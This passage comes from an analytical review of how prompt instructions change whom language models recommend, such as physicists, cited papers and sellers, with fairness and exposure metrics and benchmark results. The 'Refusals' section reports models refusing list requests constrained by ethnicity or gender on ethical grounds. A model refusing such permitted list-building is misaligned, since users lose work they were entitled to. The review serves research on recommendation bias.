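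| Names, but not groups | Name overlap falls and group shares stay the same | Three new men replace three other men |
| The group count, but not exposure | The group's share of names rises and its exposure share does not | Two more women appear, in the last places |
| Group exposure, but only for a few well-known members | Exposure share rises, with few distinct people and a high Gini coefficient within the group | The same four women take good places in every list |
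| Exposure for many different people | Exposure share rises, with many distinct people and a low Gini coefficient within the group | Forty women take turns in those places |

One can check whether an instruction changed only the explanation by comparing the recommendation lists and ignoring the prose around them. Rank-biased overlap is useful for this because it gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) applies it to ten runs of the same request. Asking for an explanation may also affect the choice, so that effect needs a separate comparison. A hiring study, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), tested each prompt in its plain form, with a fairness statement, with a request for reasons, and with both.

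Replacing names with others from the same groups can still redistribute exposure. If the organiser asks for less-cited physicists and ten little-known men replace ten famous ones, exposure has moved to people who would otherwise have had less, although women gained nothing. The same result would be a failure if the instruction had been about gender.

The group count is misleading when the added people rank low. The women added to the organiser's instructed list are near the bottom, so a reader who tends to stop early would see no more women than before.

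### Four women or forty

Suppose the instruction works well by every group measure. The organiser's colleagues run the request 100 times, and each list of ten has four women, in the same well-spread positions as in the mixed list. Women then hold 400 of the 1,000 places, which could go to the same four women every time or to forty women ten times each. Group share, exposure share and AWRF are the same in both cases because they add up everyone in the group before making any comparison.

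This is a known weakness of group constraints. Singh and Joachims observed that after they equalised exposure between groups, exposure within a group still fell just as steeply down the ranking. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (2019) points out that diversity constraints can force unfairness within groups, and that this may affect lower-scoring groups most. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) addresses this by seeking fairness to individuals among the rankings that satisfy the group constraints.

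The simplest measure that distinguishes the two cases is the number of different women. But it can mislead if four women take nearly all the places and 36 others appear once each. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally exposure falls among the n people in a group:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2n²ē)

where eᵢ is a person's total exposure over all the lists and ē is the group's average. It is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group gets everything.

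The Gini coefficient must include the women who were never recommended. If it covers only those who were, four women recommended 100 times each score 0 (perfect equality), the same as forty women recommended ten times each. Including everyone is easy when the model chooses from a supplied pool, but harder when it names people from memory, because nobody knows who could have appeared.

A measure from research on fiction avoids this problem. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) calculated the probability that two characters drawn at random from a set of stories have the same name:

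C = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where cᵢ is how often name i occurs and N is the total number of occurrences. Applied to the women's 400 places, it gives the chance that two of those places belong to the same woman.

It is also possible to split inequality exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) proposed doing this for algorithms in general, and Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, applied it to exposure in recommender systems. One of their measures is the Theil index:

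T = (1/M) × Σⱼ (eⱼ/ē) × ln(eⱼ/ē) = T(between) + T(within)

where M is the number of people in the whole pool and ē is now the pool's average. The part between groups is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's average.

Here are the measures for a pool of forty women and sixty men, with the men's 600 places spread evenly. For simplicity, every place counts equally.

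| | Four women, 100 places each | Four women, 91 each, and 36 women, one each | Forty women, ten each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of places | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Different women named | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Gini, all forty women | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Gini, only women named | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Chance that two places go to the same woman | 24.8% | 20.5% | 2.3% |
| Theil index between groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |
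| Theil index within groups | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0 |

Parity is perfect in all three columns, and all the inequality is among the women.

The Gini coefficient can fall even if the least visible people don't gain. In one of the product-recommendation tests by Li and colleagues, a fairness method reduced it from 0.918 to 0.894, but another inequality measure, which gives more weight to the least exposed providers, rose from 9.5 to 13.2. That measure becomes unstable when many people have no exposure at all, as happens with short lists, so it helps to report how many people in the pool never appeared.

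### New names can become new favourites

An instruction may also remove the usual names but concentrate attention on their replacements. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this with 20 models that often gave fictional characters the same few names, such as Elara and Elias. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce concentration overall. Concentration rose in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was within the range of chance.

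Banning each model's 20 favourite names worked better. The chance that two characters shared one of the old favourites fell from 7.0 to 0.2 per cent, but the chance that they shared a new one reached 1.4 per cent, the highest of any method tested. The paper's claim that the new names concentrated just as heavily is an overstatement, because total concentration fell by more than three quarters. One drawback of the ban was that the share of English names matching a register of real first names fell from 52 to 20 per cent.

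These figures don't carry over to physicists, because a model has more freedom to invent in fiction than for a conference. The method of separating old favourites from new ones still applies. If the organiser's instruction replaces one famous woman with another on 80 lists, the recommendations are just as concentrated as before.

### How many people models name

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured how many different people models choose when asked for one. They use "epistemic diversity" to mean the range of valid answers a model makes available, not the number of groups those answers represent. They gave ten models requests such as "Name a well-known physicist" or "Write a short article about a well-known physicist", covering six professions and six formats. Each answer concerned one main person, so a person's share of the answers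 is also their share of exposure.

Under ordinary prompting, ten separate answers to a request contained only 2.9 different valid names on average. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles about a well-known physicist. Across all models and formats, the answers covered 6 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists and 24 per cent of those on its list of women philosophers. Some concentration is reasonable when the request asks for someone well known. But every valid answer about women philosophers named a woman and three quarters of the list still never appeared, so meeting a group target does not ensure that recommendations are spread widely within the group.

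The researchers then asked for variety in three ways. Asking "Can you suggest a different person?" over ten turns gave 8.2 names on average, and starting a new conversation each time with a list of people to exclude gave 7.8. Asking for ten responses at once gave fewer names per model than either, but still more than ordinary prompting. The most frequent person's share fell from about 11.5 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent.

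More names in one conversation doesn't mean that different users see different people. A smaller test used the request "Name a well-known computer scientist" with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5:

| Different valid names in 100 answers | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate requests | 4 | 5 |
| Ten conversations of ten turns each | 17 | 22 |
| 100 requests, each excluding everyone named so far | 79 | 72 |

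If ten organisers each asked GPT-4o for alternatives until they had ten names, they would have only about 17 different people between them. Excluding people by name produced a much wider range of people, but someone has to keep the list, and a model can run out of valid names. Over 100 rounds, 71 per cent of the names from Qwen 2.5, the smallest model, were invalid.

Exclusion also led different models to the same people. After ten rounds per request, the ten models together named 275 people under exclusion and 511 in the ten-turn conversations, although each model named similar numbers under both. An instruction can therefore spread one model's recommendations across more people while organisers who use different models still converge on the same names.

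Kirsten and colleagues also changed "a well-known computer scientist" to "any well-known computer scientist". This hardly affected the number of names, which averaged 33.2 with "a" and 32.7 with "any" over the two models and three ways of asking. The two sets of names had an overlap of only 0.43 to 0.67, but the paper gives no overlap for two runs with the same wording, so the difference could be entirely due to chance.

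### Results that count against redistribution

The researcher should decide before the test which results would count against redistribution. The most basic is that lists made with the instruction differ from lists made with the neutral line no more than reruns of the same prompt differ from each other. An effect that appears with one wording but disappears when the instruction is paraphrased is also weak evidence of redistribution, because few organisers will type that exact line.

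If women's share of the names rises but their exposure share doesn't rise under any plausible weight, the instruction has changed only the count. If their exposure share rises under some weights but not others, the researcher should report both results.

If women's share of exposure rises but nearly all of the gain goes to women who already appeared often, or to a few new ones who then appear everywhere, the result is evidence against wider redistribution. Comparisons of how many different women appear should use the same number of lists in each condition, since more lists produce more names. Names that match no real person should count as lost exposure, because nobody can invite them.

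A change in recommendations also has to last to count as redistribution. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected their answers within a few days and make no claim about longer periods. Showing a lasting shift would require repeating the test later and on newer versions of the model.

Finding no effect in a small test is not evidence that the instruction does nothing. With ten lists per version and the same standard deviation of ten points, the 95 per cent margin of error is about nine points either way, so the test would usually miss a real gain of five points.

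## Asking for a different list when the model names people from memory

LLMScholarBench provides the fullest evidence on what an instruction changes when an organiser asks for physicists without supplying candidates. Espín-Noboa and Méndez presented this benchmark of 22 models at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026. It extends the physics audit by Barolo and colleagues.

### Twelve versions of one request

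The basic prompt asked for leading physicists who had published in APS journals. It told the model to check each person against the stated criteria, leave out duplicates and order the list by relevance. To test instructions, Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for the top 100 experts and changed only the criteria, in twelve ways:

| Kind of instruction | Versions |
|---|---|
| General diversity | A diverse list, with no dimension named |
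| Gender | Equal representation; only female, only male or only gender-neutral names |
| Ethnicity | Equal representation; only Asian, only White, only Latino or only Black names |
| Citations | Fewer than 1,000 citations; more than 1,000 citations |

The lists were long because group shares on short ones are too unstable to compare. The results may not apply to an organiser who wants ten names, because a model that has to name 100 physicists already goes well past the famous ones. Even without an instruction, the share of names that matched a real author fell from 95 per cent when the models gave five names to 86 per cent when they gave 100.

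The researchers sent each prompt to 20 of the models twice a day for 31 days, or 62 times in all. They queried the two Gemini models over ten days. When an answer was unusable, they retried up to twice and kept the first usable list.

Consecutive answers to the plain top-100 request had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.28, which means about 44 names in common for two full lists of 100.

The benchmark's controls are weaker. It compares each instruction with the plain request but doesn't test a request with a neutral line added. It also uses only one template, so it can't show whether a paraphrase would have the same effect. However, the twelve versions partly serve as controls for one another. A request for only men has the same form as a request for only women, so differences between their results are unlikely to come from adding a constraint alone.

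### How the benchmark scores a list

Three of the benchmark's nine metrics matter most here. Factuality counts each name on a list only once:

Factuality = (different names that match an APS author) / (different names on the list)

Diversity is normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the matched people are spread over categories:

Diversity = −Σ p(f) log p(f) / log K

Parity measures how closely their group shares match those of all APS authors:

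Parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p(f) − q(f)|

Here p(f) is the share of matched people in category f, q(f) is that category's share of APS authors, and K is the number of categories. All three scores run from 0 to 1. Software guesses gender and ethnicity from names.

A name counts as a match even if its spelling differs slightly or several authors share it, so an invented physicist with a common name can pass as real. A real physicist who never published in an APS journal can fail the check.

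Diversity and parity count only matched names, so a model can't raise either score by inventing women. Suppose the plain list has 100 names, of which 86 match, including 13 women. The instructed list has 50 women and 50 men, of whom 30 women and 45 men match. Factuality falls from 0.86 to 0.75, and women's share of the matched names rises from 15 to 40 per cent. The organiser has 17 more women to invite, but 25 names on the list may not belong to anyone they can invite, compared with 14 on the plain list.

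### More balanced lists, fewer matching names

In the benchmark, asking for equal representation of the genders raised gender diversity but hardly changed gender parity, and factuality fell. The lists also became more varied in career profile (publications, citations and career stage). The paper plots these effects without printing their values, so their direction is clearer than their size.

Of the four gender requests, asking only for women lowered factuality the most and gave the lowest parity. Factuality fell across the models. Asking only for men, or only for people with gender-neutral names, had little effect on the make-up of the lists, roughly as expected if the plain lists already consist mostly of men.

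The models may have run out of women they could name reliably and invented names, or some of the unmatched women may be real physicists who publish elsewhere. The same ambiguity affects the request for only Black physicists, which reduced factuality more than any other ethnicity request. Espín-Noboa and Méndez attribute this drop to the models inventing more names beyond those the APS records cover. Looking up a sample of the unmatched names by hand would show how many of these people exist.

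Career stage mattered too, as in the earlier physics audit. Factuality was 0.73 for early-career physicists and 0.90 for senior ones. A request about career stage can also change the gender balance. The early-career request didn't mention gender, but it gave the highest gender diversity of any task, 0.87, compared with 0.64 for senior physicists.

It was much less successful at finding early-career physicists. Only 15 per cent of the names met the benchmark's definition of early career, at most ten years of publishing. When the request was for senior physicists, defined as those with at least 20 years of publishing, 80 per cent of the names qualified. An organiser who wanted newcomers would have received a more mixed list, but one made up mostly of established people.

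### Why parity can stay still

A request for gender balance can raise diversity without changing parity, because parity depends on the size of the gap between women's share of the list and their share of the reference, not on its direction. With two groups, the formula reduces to 1 minus that gap. If women are 15 per cent of the reference, a list with 5 per cent women and a list with 25 per cent women are both ten percentage points away, so both score 0.90.

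| Women on the list | Diversity | Parity against a 15% reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 15% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.15 |

If the reference is 15 per cent women, an instruction that raises their share of a list from 5 to 25 per cent leaves parity unchanged, because both lists are 10 points from the reference. Plain subtraction, as in the simplest version of AWRF, would show −10 points before the instruction and +10 after it. Averaging over models can also hide movement, because one model may approach the reference while another overshoots it.

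The table also shows why asking only for men lowers parity so little. An all-male list scores 0.85 for parity because men are 85 per cent of the reference, while an all-female list scores 0.15. Espín-Noboa and Méndez note that a women-only list must violate parity because the APS data contain so few women. A low score for a women-only request means that the model did what the user asked, and isn't evidence that the request was unfair.

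A list with exactly half women gets the best possible diversity score in the table but only 0.65 for parity, because the parity metric uses a different reference distribution from the one the user asked for.

The diversity scores are hard to convert back into percentages of women. The paper lists neutral names as a third gender category. If the formula divides by the logarithm of three, a list of 50 women and 50 men with no neutral names scores only 0.63. The plain top-100 lists averaged 0.61, a score that quite different gender mixes could produce.

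### Refusals

Adding any of the constraints generally made models refuse more often, and slightly fewer requests produced a usable list. Some refusals were on ethical grounds. One response described selecting physicists with "perceived white names" as "deeply problematic and unethical", and others gave similar reasons for refusing to select Black names. Ethical objections made up a larger share of refusals with the constraints than without them.

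The wording may have contributed, since few organisers would ask for people with "perceived Black names". Models might be less resistant to a request to include Black physicists, but the benchmark doesn't compare the two wordings.

The refusal rates should also be read with caution. Llama 3.3 70B has a refusal rate of 0.91 in the tests without constraints, yet it gave a usable list within three attempts practically every time. If no response counted as both a refusal and a usable list, its refusal rate could be at most about two thirds. The method first looks for words such as "cannot" and "because", so it seems to have counted some ordinary explanations as refusals. An instruction that leads a model to explain its choices could raise the count for the same reason, although the quoted objections are clearly real refusals.

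Refusals can also distort the other results, because only usable answers count toward factuality, diversity and parity. If an instruction makes some models refuse more than others, the averages with and without it come from different mixes of models. Comparing each model with itself, with and without the instruction, avoids this problem, and the paper includes plots for each model.

### Ethnicity, general diversity and citations

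Asking for equal representation of ethnic groups raised ethnic diversity but also led to more refusals and lower factuality. The paper's main text describes balanced requests as increasing both gender and ethnic diversity, but the appendix shows that each request mainly raised diversity on the dimension it named and had little effect on the other. An organiser who wants a list balanced by gender and ethnicity would probably have to ask for both.

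The general request for a diverse list had less effect than specific requests. It raised gender diversity but didn't reliably increase diversity in ethnicity, publications or citations, and it often reduced factuality, much as specific requests did. The models seem to have treated "diverse" as mainly about gender.

The citation limit comes closest to asking for redistribution, because it targets fame directly. Requests for physicists with fewer than 1,000 citations produced more diverse lists with more varied careers, but also more refusals, fewer usable lists and lower factuality. The benchmark checks whether the people named match the requested field, decade and career stage, but it reports no such check for the citation limit. Many of the physicists named may have had more than 1,000 citations, because the models did badly when asked for early-career physicists.

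Prominence is also where the plain lists differ most from the field. Across models and tasks, gender parity ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, while parity for citation levels ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The citation categories run from the bottom half of APS authors to the top 5 per cent, so a list drawn entirely from the top category would score about 0.05. A list of leading experts would naturally include more highly cited authors than the field as a whole, but the gap suggests that an instruction about gender alone leaves most of the concentration on these authors in place.

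In one appendix, Espín-Noboa and Méndez add up the parity scores for gender, ethnicity, publications and citations, and conclude that constraints improve the total. But the totals with constraints come from lists of 100, while the totals without them average over all tasks, and the researchers warn against comparing the two directly. The gain appears to contradict the flat result for gender parity, though some of it may come from naming less prominent people.

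### The order of the names doesn't count

None of the nine metrics uses rank. The prompt asked for the names in order of relevance, but shuffling every list would not change the scores. The experiment therefore shows that instructions changed the composition of the lists, but not whether they changed exposure.

On a list of 100, the difference can be large. Suppose 25 of the 100 names are women and all of them match:

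| Women's exposure share under | Women in places 1 to 25 | Women in places 76 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% |
| 1 / log₂(r + 1) | 39% | 18% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.1 | 93% | 0.03% |

Diversity is 0.81 and parity is 0.90 in every cell. The benchmark would score a model as equally successful whether it put the women first or added them at the end of its usual list. The authors have released their data, so if the stored lists preserve the original order, other researchers could calculate exposure shares without querying the models again.

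Nor do the metrics count how many different women appeared over the 62 runs, so concentration within the group remains unmeasured.

### More randomness and web search

A user who wants different names can also keep the same prompt and raise the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried seven values, from 0 to 2. Higher temperatures generally made successive lists less alike and lowered factuality, and more answers became unusable. The mix of groups in the lists, measured by diversity and parity, stayed almost the same.

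The authors conclude that randomness doesn't broaden coverage of the field, which is right for group shares. But if successive lists share fewer names, more physicists may appear across many answers, even if they belong to the same groups and have similar careers. Counting the distinct matched people across the runs would settle this.

Web search might reduce the number of invented names, but the benchmark tested it only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Without a representation instruction, search kept factuality high and sometimes improved it a little, but gender and ethnic diversity fell. The authors suggest that people who are easy to find online tend to be senior or based in richer countries. A search for experts may therefore return the people who already get most of the attention.

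Search also did little to make the instructions more effective. With the gender requests, it reduced refusals but also the share of usable lists, while factuality, diversity and parity stayed largely the same. With the request for only Black physicists, search lowered factuality further and increased duplicates. With the request for less-cited physicists, it made the lists less diverse in gender and ethnicity, and the career profiles of the people on them more alike.

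The exceptions were the requests for equal ethnic representation and for only Latino physicists, where gender diversity improved with search. These results come from two models from one company, so it is hard to tell whether they reflect search in general or the way Gemini uses it.

### Telling the model where the user is

A line in the prompt can change a list considerably without asking for diversity. In the audit of 43 models by Sanchez-Guzman and colleagues, every prompt began by asking the model to adopt a persona, either a PhD student looking for an adviser or a recruiter. The persona was in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa, and the prompt was in English, Spanish or German.

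The researchers combined these with six disciplines, two subfields in each, two career stages and lists of one, five or ten names. This gave 2,160 prompts, which they sent ten times to each model, for 928,800 queries in all. They then estimated how much of the variation in each metric came from each part of the prompt:

| Share of variation explained by | Gender diversity | Ethnic diversity | Diversity of countries | Gender parity |
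|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 4% | 24% | 31% | 2% |
| Language | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Role | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Length of list | 1% | 1% | 9% | 16% |
| Choice of model | 3% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Changing the location affected the ethnic and geographic mix far more than changing the model did, but had only a small effect on gender diversity. The language of the prompt and the user's role made practically no difference.

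The prompt never asked for local scholars, but the models often named them. Among the names that matched a real scholar, 92 per cent belonged to people working in Japan when the prompt mentioned Japan, and 45 per cent to people working in Ecuador when it mentioned Ecuador. The location seems to have limited whom the models considered, which helps explain why the lists for Japan were the least diverse in ethnicity and nationality.

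An organiser in Quito might therefore help nearby scholars more by adding a line about location to the prompt than by adding one about diversity. The line about location would help people in one country, but it would not spread attention more evenly. Lists for Japan favoured highly cited scholars more than lists for any other country did. Errors in the records may explain some of this, since databases sometimes merge people whose Asian names look the same in Latin script and credit them with one another's papers.

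Accuracy also varied with the location an organiser mentioned, even when the rest of the sentence was the same. The share of names that could be matched to a real scholar was 84 per cent for Japan, 77 per cent for Ecuador and 57 per cent for South Africa.

The effect of list length on parity is largely arithmetic. If women are 15 per cent of the reference and a program picks scholars at random, the average parity is about 0.75 for a list of one and 0.91 for ten, because ten people can come closer than one to matching the proportions of a whole field. Sanchez-Guzman and colleagues make the same point about their own result. Anyone testing an instruction should therefore keep the number of names constant, including the number left after removing those without a match.

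Although these lists had at most ten names, the study's metrics ignore rank too. The study shows that a stated location changes who appears, but it doesn't show whether local scholars are listed first or last.

### Asking in several languages

Another way to widen a list is to send several versions of the request and combine the answers. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, translated each question into different languages and added a cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant". An enhanced version also gave the assistant a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. They then translated the answers back into English and combined them.

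The test of how models name people used the People Diversity Dataset, which has 105 questions such as "Name some writers that inspire you". The dataset comes from *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models* by Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023). Wang and colleagues asked for ten names each in English, Chinese and Japanese, so every question produced 30 names. GPT-4o-mini labelled each person's nationality, ethnicity and region, and the researchers calculated normalised entropy for each of these three attributes.

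One alternative added "Please try to be as diverse as possible" to the English prompt. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also used three differently worded prompts for this method and combined the 30 names. The request leaves the meaning of "diverse" up to the model, and in the physics benchmark a similar request reliably helped only with gender. Multilingual prompting specifically targets cultural diversity, and whoever chooses the languages also chooses which cultures the list will draw on.

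Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models. They report in their abstract that multilingual prompting consistently produced more diversity than techniques such as raising the temperature, giving the model personas and asking it to build on its previous answers. The gain generally grew as they added languages. The abstract doesn't give a separate result for the plain request, so it doesn't show how large any advantage over that request is.

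Part of this gain is built into the method. If a question in Chinese brings up Chinese writers and a question in Japanese brings up Japanese ones, the combined list will cover more nationalities than three lists in English. In a human evaluation, prompts in a culture's own language also led to fewer invented people than English prompts with the same cultural cues. For Chinese singers, the English prompts were more likely to produce random Chinese names. Prompting in other languages might therefore avoid some of the loss of factuality seen in the physics benchmark, but nobody has shown that this works for physicists or for gender.

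In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues found that changing the language without adding a cultural cue didn't increase diversity. That fits the near-zero effect of language among the 43 models, where the English, Spanish and German prompts all named the same locations.

How the three lists are presented to the user also affects exposure. Wang and colleagues joined them, but also suggest summarising them or picking one at random. With a random pick, names from all three languages appear over many requests, but each user sees a list from only one. If the lists are joined end to end with English first, the English names fill places 1 to 10 and receive half of the exposure under the logarithmic weight, while the Chinese and Japanese names share the other half. Taking one name from each list in turn would spread exposure much more evenly without changing the entropy score.

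## Instructions when the model chooses from a supplied pool

When the organiser pastes in forty abstracts and asks for the ten best, invented names are mostly no longer a problem, but the selection can still be lopsided. Whether an added instruction can correct this depends on the cause. The model may respond to the names on the abstracts or to the authors' reputations, or it may favour topics that men in the pool write about more often.

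### Changing only the names

*Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) tested the first possibility with references. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) received the title and abstract of a research article and had to select the most relevant papers from a pool of those it cites. The 660 articles came from 22 fields and appeared in April and May 2024, after the models' training data ended. The experiment replaced the author names on each cited paper with invented English names, either all male or all female, and left the titles and abstracts unchanged.

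The pools held 20, 30 or 48 papers, from which the models usually chose ten. When five papers in a pool of 20 had women's names, the model received four versions of the pool, each with women's names on a different five papers. Every paper therefore appeared once under women's names and three times under men's, always in the same place in the list. A model unaffected by the names would pick the same papers all four times.

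The paper uses two measures. The selection rate ratio compares a gender's share of the chosen papers with its share of the pool, so 1 means proportional:

SRR(g) = (g's share of the selected papers) / (g's share of the pool)

The normalised selection difference compares the two genders directly:

NSD = (rate for men − rate for women) / (rate for men + rate for women)

Each rate is the number of times the model selected papers with that gender's names, divided by the number of times such papers appeared. The score runs from −1, when the model selects only papers with women's names, to +1, when it selects only papers with men's names.

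The first two columns of figures below are the paper's overall NSD scores. The last two are half the sum of those scores, which shows how far a model leans towards men regardless of the pool's gender mix, and half their difference, which shows how far it leans towards the larger group.

| Model | Women in the minority | Women in the majority | Lean towards men | Lean towards the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
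| GPT-4o | +0.031 | +0.020 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.011 | +0.011 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku | +0.016 | −0.030 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.020 | −0.021 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o favoured men whether the pool was mostly men or mostly women, while the two Claude models favoured whichever gender was more common. No model showed a significant difference in evenly split pools. This is unexpected for GPT-4o, because a general preference for men should appear there too. Either its preference depends on an imbalance in the pool, or the preference was present in even pools but not detected.

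All of these differences are small. If five of 20 papers have women's names and the model picks ten, equal treatment gives 2.5 papers by women. At GPT-4o's average score of 0.031, the figure is 2.39, or one fewer paper by women in about every nine lists. The selection rate ratios are 0.95 for women and 1.02 for men. Changing the pool would have a much larger effect, since raising the number of women's papers in it from five to ten would add about 2.5 to every list.

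### Asking for neutral treatment

Jiangen He then added three notes to the end of the prompt for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. The first made relevance the main criterion. The second told the model not to favour male-authored papers or the gender that dominates the list. The third read, "Do not guess gender from names. Treat all authors neutrally."

The notes reduced the differences only modestly, and the reduction was neither significant nor consistent across pools. When women were the majority, the notes strengthened the bias towards the majority. The paper plots these results but does not give the numerical values.

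The second and third notes conflict. To avoid favouring the dominant gender, a model has to identify which gender dominates, but the third note instructs it not to. Because the three notes always appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them had an effect. It also had no neutral line of similar length for comparison.

The notes may have nudged choices slightly towards women everywhere, because they warn only against preferring male-authored papers. This would explain the mixed result, since it would shrink the gap wherever a model favoured men and widen it where Claude Sonnet already favoured a female majority. Notes that warned against preferring female-authored papers instead would test this explanation.

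The small starting differences also make any improvement hard to detect. For the pool of 20, if the lists were independent random draws, detecting the complete removal of GPT-4o's gap 80 per cent of the time would take about 1,200 lists with the notes and 1,200 without. Detecting a halving would take about 4,700 of each. The 660 articles yield 2,640 lists of this kind, and rotating the names makes the comparison more precise than random draws would. A partial improvement could still have gone unnoticed, but even notes that worked perfectly would have changed very few references.

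The experiment also doesn't measure exposure. The prompt told the models to put the most relevant papers first, but NSD counts first and tenth place equally. Adding up position weights instead of counting selections would fix this, and it can change the result. The organiser's instructed list, chosen from a pool of 12 women and 28 men, has four women, in places seven to ten. Its NSD is −0.22 if every place counts equally, which suggests that the model favoured women, but +0.07 with logarithmic weights, which suggests that it slightly favoured men.

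### Asking the model to disregard prestige

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reputation on models' recommendations. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 topics in computer science, supplied ten papers with each question, and asked eight models to recommend one paper. They kept the titles and abstracts fixed but changed the signals of prestige: the publication venue, the citation count, and the authors' affiliations and h-indices, which measure how many well-cited papers a researcher has. The papers' listed authors had invented names, so no model could recognise a famous researcher.

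One condition swapped these details between high-prestige and low-prestige papers. Top-tier papers made up 30 per cent of the candidates and received 52.1 per cent of the recommendations with their real details. After the swap, the same papers received 32.5 per cent, while the share going to low-tier papers rose from 11.8 to 20.2 per cent. Each answer included only one paper, so these are also shares of exposure, which prestige clearly affected.

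The study also tested two instructions to the model. The mild one was to judge papers only on technical contribution, method and relevance, and to disregard fame, institution, h-index and citation counts. The strong one was to ignore all signs of prestige, including the venue, and judge only by the abstract.

| | No instruction | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changed after the swap | 44.2% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
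| Explanation mentioned authority | 31.6% | 13.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction cut the changes by more than a quarter. The mild one had little effect on average, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Both affected the explanations much more than the choices. Jinadu and colleagues call this a "say-do gap", and it is close to a purely cosmetic change, in which an instruction alters only the explanation. But part of the gap comes from the wording, because the models stopped talking about prestige partly at the user's request. The mild instruction also told the model to explain its choice by technical merit, and the strong one told it to use the abstract alone.

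The mild instruction seems to have backfired on the three most capable models. The share of changed recommendations rose from 21.2 to 26.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, from 27.6 to 32.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4 to 28.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is significant alone, but the three together are (p = 0.02).

The reason may be that the mild instruction's list of things to disregard left out venue. In a pilot with three smaller models, venue had the most influence, with a weight of 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.14 for citations and 0.03 for affiliation. A model that stopped using the other signals may therefore have relied more on venue. The strong instruction named venue and reduced the changes in all eight models. But it was also more emphatic and restricted the model to the abstract, so the experiment can't show that naming venue made the difference.

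Some of the changes in the table probably have nothing to do with prestige. The paper reports no reruns of identical prompts, so it can't separate the effect of prestige from chance variation. If the strong instruction also made the answers more stable, that would also have reduced the number of changes. The paper gives each tier's share of recommendations only for the three prompts combined, so it doesn't show whether the strong instruction moved exposure to less prominent researchers. The team has released all the responses, so others could work this out.

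The strong instruction would not protect the organiser against exaggerated credentials either. In another condition, the researchers gave mid-tier papers inflated citation counts and h-indices, along with elite venues and affiliations. This changed 21.8 per cent of recommendations without an instruction and 21.0 per cent with the strong one.

### Telling a model what to look for

Instructions to disregard the news outlet or shop have also had little effect. In one test, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked them to choose one. Hiding the outlets changed the choices substantially, but telling the models not to favour any outlet barely changed them and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

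The models responded much more when the researchers named a specific goal. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4 to 70 per cent. The sellers were mostly unknown, so the model had weaker prior preferences to overcome. The two tests also don't compare the two kinds of wording directly.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, made a closer comparison. They paired products that met the same requirements, one from a retailer the model tended to favour and one from a retailer it tended to avoid. The five models chose the favoured retailer's product between 69 and 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried three changes separately:

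| Change | Effect on choosing the favoured retailer |
|---|---|
| A line stating that the source has no relation to the price | −1.1 to +1.3 points |
| A line stating that the other retailer is usually cheap | −7.4 to −22.5 points |
| The same suitable price added to both descriptions | −2.8 to −28.3 points |

Song and colleagues suggest that when a description omits the price, the models rely on assumptions about the retailer. Telling the models that source and price were unrelated barely affected those assumptions, while telling them the opposite of what they assumed partly offset them.

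That second approach would suit the conference poorly. The organiser would have to know in advance which group the model undervalues, then make a general claim about it, such as that women give better talks. Supplying the missing information seems more promising. If the organiser cares about speaking ability, a line on each candidate's previous talks would leave the model less to guess from a name or university. None of these studies tested this with people, and the benefit in the shopping test varied widely between models.

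### Six objectives for choosing posts

In all these experiments, the model could see what the instruction told it to disregard. In *Polarization by Default*, however, Pagan and colleagues showed the models only the text of social media posts, with no names or profiles, and varied a one-line header that set the objective. The study shows how much changing the objective can alter whose posts the models select. It doesn't show what a fairness instruction would do, because none of the six headers asked for fairness or mentioned a group.

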